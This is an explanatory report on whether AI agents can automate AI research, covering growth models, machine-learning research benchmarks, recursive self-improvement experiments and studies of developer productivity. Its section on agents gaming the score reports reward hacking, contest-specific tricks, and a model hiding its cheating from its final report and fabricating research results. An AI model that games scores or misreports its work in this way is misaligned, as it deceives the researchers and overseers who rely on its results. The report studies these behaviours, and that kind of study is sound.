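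There are two good replies. First, agents are best at tasks with checkable results, which are common in AI research, so companies may automate their own research first even if other work is worth more. Second, a β of 3 describes the whole economy, while the previous section's estimates for AI, where algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, suggest that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly in that field.

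Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build on the second point by modelling several fields of research that help one another. Better software helps to design chips, for example, and better chips run more software research. In their model, growth explodes if these links between fields, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In symbols, the condition is:

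ρ(M) > 1

M is a table with a row and a column for each field or other input that builds up over time. Each entry is the percentage by which yearly progress in the row's field rises when the column's field improves by 1%. The table's dominant eigenvalue, ρ(M), measures the combined strength of all the links.

Suppose there are only two fields, software and hardware. A 1% improvement in software adds 0.8% to the next year's progress in software, so software alone falls 0.2 short of sustaining its growth rate. Hardware's effect on itself is 0.5, so its shortfall is 0.5. A 1% improvement in hardware also adds 0.4% to progress in software, and a 1% improvement in software adds 0.3% to progress in hardware. When both fields fall short alone, growth explodes if the product of the cross-effects exceeds the product of the shortfalls. Here the cross-effects give 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the shortfalls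 give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so growth explodes, but only narrowly, with ρ(M) at about 1.03.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, produced infinite growth within six years. But full automation of software research is a very large assumption, and the simulation doesn't show how soon it might happen. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if further tasks are automated fast enough.

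### How strong the economic loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. In the notation of the previous section, with β again describing AI research, it becomes:

(λ/β) × a × b + y × (t + d) + (λ/β) × b × y × c > 1

There are four new elasticities:

- y is the percentage by which output rises when capabilities rise by 1%.
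- t and d are the percentages by which capabilities rise with 1% more training compute and 1% more data.
- c is the percentage by which research effort rises with 1% more computing power for experiments and agents.

The first term represents the old research loop. In the loop represented by the second term, output pays for training compute and data, and in the third, it pays for computing power for research. If AI has no effect on output, y is zero and only the old research loop remains.

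Nobody has measured y, but the condition shows roughly how large it would have to be. This estimate keeps the return to research at 1, sets both b and t at 6.5, and ignores data. It also assumes that labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest. The research loop then has a strength of about 0.2, so the economic terms have to supply the other 0.8. To do so, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise output by about 7.5%. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would have had to more than triple output.

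No economy has grown like that, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenues have grown around threefold a year. They point out that y can also stand for the effect of better models on one company's revenue, so the economic loop could be strong for a single company while barely affecting GDP. Revenue growth overstates the loop's strength, because some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models. A single company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, which the whole industry can't do.

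### Faster research in an unchanged economy

AI research could accelerate without economic growth accelerating too, even if companies had plenty of money for chips. This is because the research loop needs only narrow capabilities, while most economic work needs broad ones.

In the previous section, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency was proportional to A^(λab − β). Broad capabilities grow at that rate multiplied by a pass-through, which is the percentage by which they rise when efficiency rises by 1%. If the pass-through stays constant, growth in broad capabilities speeds up whenever growth in efficiency does. But suppose λab − β is 0.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster, while the pass-through falls by 0.5% for every 1% gain in efficiency. The growth rate of broad capabilities is then proportional to A^(−0.3), so their growth slows as algorithms improve.

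The pass-through might fall because of the data shortage described earlier, which is worst for work whose results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. They expect breakthroughs in areas such as mathematics and computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

GDP is therefore a poor guide to what is happening inside AI companies. Growth staying at 2% would be evidence against an economic turning point, but very weak evidence about whether progress in AI research was speeding up further progress.

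### Weak links

Broad capabilities might also raise output less than expected. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that production is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones's main evidence is that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year on average since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Growth has stayed near that rate even though a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises the argument.

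Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the effect. Suppose that AI makes a set of tasks free and unlimited, and that those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs. Output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. If σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the multiplier is 1/(1 − s). Output then behaves like the speed of a job done in consecutive stages. If a stage that takes 2% of the time becomes instant, the job takes 98% as long, and a team can do about 2% more jobs in the same period. If that stage used to take half the time, the team can do twice as many.

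| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| One third | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would barely raise output at any of these values of σ. The row for one third uses Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work. At their σ of 0.3, the gain is only 19%. The results for large shares depend heavily on σ, and at a σ of 1 even one free task would make output infinite.

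The condition for explosive growth in the earlier table assumes a σ of 1. If σ is lower, Aghion and colleagues find that machines have to do every task before growth can explode. Even a superintelligence might not be enough, because physical laws limit some technologies. They point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits how efficient a power station can be.

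The formula assumes a fixed list of automated tasks, but AI would probably keep taking on more. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation spreads and produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across US private business, growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them, so we can't tell from current growth figures which of these futures is coming.

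In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even the faster case is too slow. In the draft the post discusses, growth in that case reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so predicts at least 30%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to economists' belief in weak links.

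The critics have a point about speed, since machines in the faster simulation gain on people by 9.5% a year at a given task, while algorithmic efficiency in AI has been tripling every year. The historical estimates behind the simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum rate at which machines have gained on people in private business falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. But faster AI doesn't remove weak links that depend on land, energy or physical work, so the basic argument holds even if the dates are wrong.

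GDP can also understate how much AI improves people's lives. Coey (2025) points out that aggregate growth can stagnate while AI transforms large parts of the economy and raises living standards. As goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further improvements in those goods add less to total growth. Longer, healthier lives, which Jones thinks AI research might bring, would hardly appear in GDP.

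### How quickly businesses adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of people and organisations adapting to them. Electric motors, for instance, brought large gains to factories only after owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around them, which took decades.

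A survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, fits this view. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three.

Businesses might adopt AI agents faster than factories adopted electric motors, because an agent might do some of the reorganising itself. An agent that could take over a remote worker's job, using the same files and instructions, would need less reorganisation than a new machine. Agents can't yet do this for most jobs, and they can't settle who is liable for their mistakes. Slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow the research loop directly, since AI companies can use a new model before anyone else does. It matters more for the economic loop, which needs paying customers.

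### What would show up in the statistics

Investment would rise first, because companies pay for data centres before anyone can use them. Construction counts towards GDP even if the data centre is never useful, but spending on imports does not. If a US data centre costs $1 billion and $700 million of that goes on foreign chips, it adds only $300 million to US GDP. This gain would end if companies stopped building.

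Gains from using AI would last longer and should appear in productivity. If the economy were approaching explosive growth, output per hour would grow faster each year, including in industries that build nothing for AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI has so far added little to measured GDP relative to its capabilities.

Overall growth would also rise, but it would have to keep rising for several years to suggest a break with the past. US growth swung widely around its 2% average during the Great Depression and the Second World War, then returned to it.

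Labour's share of income should fall if machines take over people's work. But a fall alone would be weak evidence of this, because labour's share was already falling before AI agents arrived. Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Labour's share could also rise during an AI boom. In their simulations with tasks that machines can never do, it eventually rises towards 100%, because human work becomes the only thing in short supply.

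## Controlled tests of agents doing machine-learning research

The growth models depend on how much research AI agents can do, and controlled tests are the most direct way to measure it. An AI company or an outside evaluator gives an agent a research problem, a computer, a limit on time or money, and a score to improve. In some tests, human experts attempt the same problem.

### One test from start to finish

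In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, the agent receives a program that trains a small language model, along with one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. It has to make the training reach a target level of accuracy as quickly as possible. It might change the model's design, adjust the learning rate or find moments when the chip sits idle. After each change it can run the training, look at the result and decide what to try next. OpenAI then compares the agent's training time with that of the original program:

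score = (original time − agent's time) / original time

Cutting a ten-minute training run to nine minutes would score 10%. A score of 100% is practically impossible because training would have to take no time.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69%, up from 2.65% for GPT-5.5. The best human solution scores 72.38%, enough to cut a ten-minute run to under three minutes. But that solution comes from a public contest in which people have built on each other's work since 2024, so it doesn't show what one expert could do in the time the agent had.

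A fairer comparison gives both sides the same amount of time. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering problems that are difficult even for leading experts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* explains that people achieved little in the first two hours while they got their bearings, but then kept making progress. Agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. They therefore outperformed the experts under short time limits and fell behind them under long ones, as the apple-picking model would predict.

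### From early benchmarks to OpenAI's index

Early scores were low. In 2024, an agent that combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a research agent from the company Weco AI, won medals in about one in six of MLE-bench's competitions. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well agents can reproduce published machine-learning papers without using the original code. The best agent in the first PaperBench study earned 21% of the available credit.

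OpenAI has since dropped or revised some of these tests, according to its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a new model). It dropped Monorepo-Bench because models were getting close to the maximum score, and OPQA after finding that some of the problems had no solution under the test's conditions. It also replaced the MLE-bench competitions that were no longer very informative about new models. The revised MLE-bench has 72 problems and ranks each solution against a set of strong ones that OpenAI generated with extra computing power. OpenAI considers this version more informative than the original but also closer to saturation.

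In July 2026 OpenAI combined several tests into an "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement. The table shows the index and the four test scores that OpenAI published with it.

| Test | The agent's task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Fix real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
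| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small model | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a raw model into a more useful one | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | | 41.7% | 57.9% |

The percentages measure different things. In PostTrainBench Lite, for example, the agent has five hours and one H100 to improve a small open model that has learned only to predict text. The agent scores 0% if the model gets no better and 100% if it matches a reference version that has had further training. If the original model solved 20% of a set of problems, the reference version solved 60% and the agent's version solved 40%, the agent would score 50%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often fell back on a narrow set of strategies.

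The index is hard to interpret. The plain average of Sol's four scores is 47%, so OpenAI must weight the tests differently, rescale them or include others. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, beat Sol on two of the four tests and came within two points of it on the index. It is also unclear how much a 16-point rise would speed up research. Despite the index's name, none of the four tests measures whether one improvement makes the next easier to find.

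GPT-6 Astra has since done better on the separate tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it beat Sol at NanoGPT and scored 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. Each bug had originally taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. The debugging score was still below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability.

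Debugging is a large part of research, so this is useful progress. But a researcher with a surprising result first has to work out whether there is a bug, and a model that is asked to fix one skips that step. Six of the test's tasks come closer to the researcher's situation by requiring the model to rediscover misbehaviour from earlier experiments without being told what to look for.

### What $10,000 of agent research buys

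Agents' results depend heavily on how much they can spend. METR (2026) therefore proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than human researchers below that budget and worse value above it.

METR estimated the cost of human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest behind OpenAI's test. Contestants train a small model to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who had spent around 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speed-up, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind every record from its code. After METR corrected for Claude's tendency to guess too low, the estimate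 was about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a March 2026 training-time record of about 86 seconds. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000, and in most runs 70–90% of the money went on computing power for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4% faster.

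GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the models' programs. Training times and results vary by chance from run to run, and the two models had counted lucky runs as improvements.

The horizons are rough estimates that depend on how much a 1% improvement cost people. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR's figure of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out the work behind published papers and much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. The starting record also included some improvements that agents had found, so there may have been fewer easy ones left. Both problems make agents look less capable than they are.

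But not all of the agents' improvements were worth having. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. METR similarly found that maintainers of ordinary software projects would have rejected about half of the agent-written code changes that passed automated tests.

The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would be less helpful for training other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by varying the same few settings. But it also measured how long each training step took and found a better way to load the data, which the maintainer called the "coolest" change. So agents can find the kind of improvement people find, though they spend much of their budget on small adjustments.

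The speedrun also offers some evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each 1% improvement took people about the same amount of work as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones model, that would put β close to zero, so a team of fixed size could keep improving the program at the same rate. This would make self-sustaining acceleration much easier. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of past effort are weak. One contributor said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but this model trains in under two minutes, and compute could still be the bottleneck for experiments on large models.

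Agents have also set records in the contest itself. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026 by how original they were. Four were joint work by a person and an AI agent, and none of the four counted as a deep idea or a breakthrough. Most recent human records didn't either, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas. Shallow ideas also don't necessarily matter less. Shallow and moderately original changes alone made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speed-up of 31 times. One of the agents, Station, discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

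Weco's Aiden did better in another public contest, Parameter Golf. It set seven official records in about 22 days, more than anyone else, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Aiden reads research papers and other contestants' code, runs experiments, and publishes results that pass its own checks. Because Aiden and other contestants build on each other's entries, the record count doesn't show how far Aiden would have got alone. Public records also leave out failed attempts. In the speedrun, METR couldn't tell how much the agents had spent or how closely people had directed them.

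### Agents that improve AI systems

In the growth models, the outcome depends on whether one improvement leads to the next. A faster training program saves money but does not show whether this happens. Several experiments come closer to testing it by having agents work on the systems that agents depend on.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves programs by trial and error. People supply a program, mark the parts the system may change, and write an automatic grader. Gemini models suggest changes, and the system keeps a varied collection of the best-scoring programs to build on. One change made a piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's overall training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was a feedback loop of sorts, but the saving was small, and faster training doesn't by itself make Gemini better at finding the next change.

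In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how a researcher asked Sol to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was working. An OpenAI researcher commented that "the automated researcher is pretty close". But another employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt them. Liu estimated that this would have taken two researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. That is a substantial saving, but the model Sol helped to build is a weaker researcher than Sol itself, scoring 41.9% on the RSI Index against Sol's 57.9%.

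In Weco's AIDE², an agent rewrites the code of another research agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog post, dates Weco's first announcement to 14 July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes the same system and eight-day run, so it is Weco's own full account of AIDE², not independent confirmation.

AIDE² works in two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to raise its score on tasks such as training a model or writing a better algorithm. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's code and past results and proposes a rewrite. The system gives the rewritten agent the same tasks and budget, then grades its work on data it hasn't seen. It keeps the rewrite only if the average grade beats the best so far.

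The outer agent could change how the research agent searched for ideas, what it remembered and which solution it submitted. It couldn't change the underlying language models, which were Gemini 3 Flash for the research agent and Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer agent. Weco's researchers chose the tasks, budgets and grading rules.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, which raised the research agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs were less successful but still accepted two and four rewrites, so the first result wasn't just luck.

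Many of the changes addressed common problems with agents. The original agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, so it could get stuck. The final agent switched between several strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also worked from short summaries of its earlier attempts, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter on the external benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget could pay for more attempts.

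The best evidence that these changes were real improvements comes from four external benchmarks that weren't used to choose them. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject that hadn't come up during the run. The rise in the original grade is slightly less convincing, because the grading script for one task failed every test case if a single one failed, and the final agent included a repair for this. The repair was legitimate, but some of the rise may come from it rather than from better research.

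The run can't show whether the improved agent was better at making improvements, because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent, running each three times. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached that level in about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. This difference would be important if it held up, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive.

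AIDE² therefore shows that an agent can make another agent better at research tasks, but not that the improvements compound. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that some systems can, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later improvements, but that no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

AIDE² kept the language models fixed, so it may also underestimate what a full loop could do. In a full loop, a company could use a better research agent to train a better model, then run the agent on that model. The growth models describe this loop, but each round would take far longer and cost far more than rewriting an agent's code. Even the ignition test was too expensive for Weco to repeat often enough to get a clear answer.

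### When agents game the score

All these experiments rely on a score, and agents sometimes raise the score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues measured it by asking agents to speed up small pieces of chip code, then putting the new code into real training programs to see whether the gains survived. The original agent's work counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent's in 32% and the human-built agent's in 39%. The drop between the original and final agents is encouraging because the system hadn't selected for less reward hacking. But the final agent still gamed the score in about a third of cases, only three fewer cases than the human-built agent.

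METR saw milder examples in the speedrun. Claude Opus 4.8 made its program stop as soon as the model first reached the target accuracy. GPT-5.5 froze part of the model when its accuracy was close to the target, which saved time on the final steps. The maintainer rejected both tricks as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target, although freezing parts of a model late in training can be a reasonable technique.

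Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated so often that its time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating. R&D World reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It judged from other evidence that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

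Cheating by an agent is most worrying for research when the agent also hides it. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, Sol often left its cheating out of its final report or played it down, while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning. Because the instructions invited cheating, the test doesn't show how often this happens in normal work. But R&D World notes that OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card cases of Sol "fabricating research results". A researcher who read only the agent's summary might base the next experiment on a fabricated result.

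Hidden tests help, as in AIDE², because an agent can't directly tune its work to a score it never sees. OpenAI also uses a language model to check PostTrainBench Lite entries for cheating and gives a zero to any that cheated. These safeguards work best when the evaluator knows exactly what a good result looks like, which researchers often don't know when they start.

### Choosing problems and judging results

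Some systems try to cover the whole research process, including choosing the idea. The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues developed with the company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. People still choose the general topic, and the system doesn't rewrite itself. In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it as planned. This was an achievement, but workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and a paper can satisfy reviewers without being useful to other researchers.

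Trehan and Chopra had less success in January 2026, when they tried four times to turn a research idea into a paper using a team of six AI agents. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper, which a conference for AI-written research accepted. Srikanth and colleagues note that common failures in such projects include drifting from the planned method and declaring success too early. Four attempts with 2025 models are weak evidence of how often today's agents would fail, but both mistakes would be hard to catch in any project without a clear score.

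AI seems to be better at generating research ideas than at judging them. In experiments by Chenglei Si and colleagues, human experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of other experts. In a follow-up study, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an AI or a human expert. Once reviewers could see the results, the AI ideas lost their advantage. A team therefore gains little from having agents suggest thousands of ideas unless the agents can also tell which ones are worth testing.

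Judging results gets harder as experiments get larger. METR could expose false progress in the speedrun by running each program at least 40 times, because each run took under two minutes. A company can't repeat a training run that costs millions of dollars that many times, so it has to judge from a few smaller experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that its NanoGPT test doesn't show whether a model could design and manage training at that scale.

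Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real research. *ARE-bench* (2026) is based on researchers' own working sessions, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the reproduction of papers to other sciences, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems. Open problems have no known answer to grade against, so evaluators need another way to recognise a good answer. One option is to choose open problems that still have a numerical score, as Anthropic did when it tested agents on an alignment problem. Anthropic points out that most alignment research has no such score.

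Most of these tests also have the agent work alone. In a company, a researcher could stop an agent that was mistaking random variation for progress, or give it a better problem. METR expects people and agents together to do much better than agents alone in some cases, but it also cites evidence that people can do worse with AI than without it.

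## How much AI speeds up human researchers and engineers

The best-known evidence that people can do worse with AI is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025, when agents were far weaker than they are now. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had spent five years on their projects, which had strict quality standards and more than a million lines of code.

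The developers listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they didn't have to use any. They submitted their code for the usual review and reported how long each job took. Because they had defined each job before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive just by writing more code.

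The 246 jobs took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings showed that the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up when they had AI, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also think the developers knew their projects too well for AI to add much, and warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. A researcher writing a quick script to test an idea is often starting a new project or working with unfamiliar code.

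The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the developers' mistake about it still matters because many later estimates of uplift come from asking people how much AI helps them.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits the cut was 4%, and the interval again included zero. The blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that the speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

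METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

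Random assignment gives a fair comparison only among the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save half an hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two. If the developer withholds those two, the trial will show a saving of 5%, even though the saving across all ten would be 22%.

This bias gets worse as agents improve, so trials of this kind become less useful as the effect grows large enough to matter. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to the AI and no-AI groups, but then even more of the heaviest users would stay away. METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

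### Doing the same work faster and doing more valuable work

Even in a perfect trial, the measured uplift would depend on which work was timed. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) describes an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code, with each document or change taking an hour. An agent then halves the time for code changes. The original four documents and four code changes now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now completes four documents and eight code changes. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so measured this way the uplift is 50%.

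Employers care about how much the value of a day's work has increased, which normally falls between the two. The table assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. In the second row, a code change that used to take five hours now takes one.

| Speed-up in coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 41% | 50% |
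| 5 times | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The gaps between the three figures widen as agents get faster, because people take on work they would never have done by hand. METR calls a job "Cadillac" work if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and its value is much less than that of the time it would once have taken. An example from Anthropic may partly fit. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save the company four years of work that it would have paid for.

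The table's ordering also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time accordingly. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that.

### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Logs of people's work with agents are much easier to collect than trial data. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To estimate how long the work took with AI, Deng counted the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same successful results without AI.

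The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold for one person to about 13-fold for another. Deng treats these figures as soft upper limits on the true uplift. When Deng compared 34 of the language model's time estimates with human ones, the model's were usually longer. Several staff also estimated their own savings at the end of the day, and all gave lower figures. One person who looked back over eight pieces of finished code would have skipped about half of them without AI.

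The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Deng imagines a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, four times as fast as without it, and another four in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. But if the researcher also spent four hours coding and four in meetings before using AI, the work of that earlier day would now take five hours, an uplift of only 1.6.

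The person with the 13-fold saving kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time. This suggests that METR's trials, which timed tasks one by one, could miss the benefit of working on several together. Epoch AI used language models in a similar way to estimate how long the output of OpenAI's Codex engineers would have taken without AI. It also regards the result as an upper limit, since engineers without AI would have built less, or something else.

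### What people report in surveys

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, to try to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on the value of their work. The median respondent said their tasks would take three times as long without AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for the value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times.

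People therefore give lower answers when asked about value, as the theory predicts. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

The sample is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Some evidence also suggests that the answers are too high. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

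The fourfold uplift at Anthropic comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff. Anthropic asked how much output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's system card for the model, published in April, gives a similar average.

That wording should rule out Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered such subtleties. An earlier questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked how Claude affected people's productivity and offered ranges such as 20–40% more done in the same time, so its answers are hard to compare with the fourfold figure.

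In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that a literal fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. Having four times as many staff would be worth less, because some work would be duplicated. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift in April 2026 was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone.

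### What eight times as much code implies

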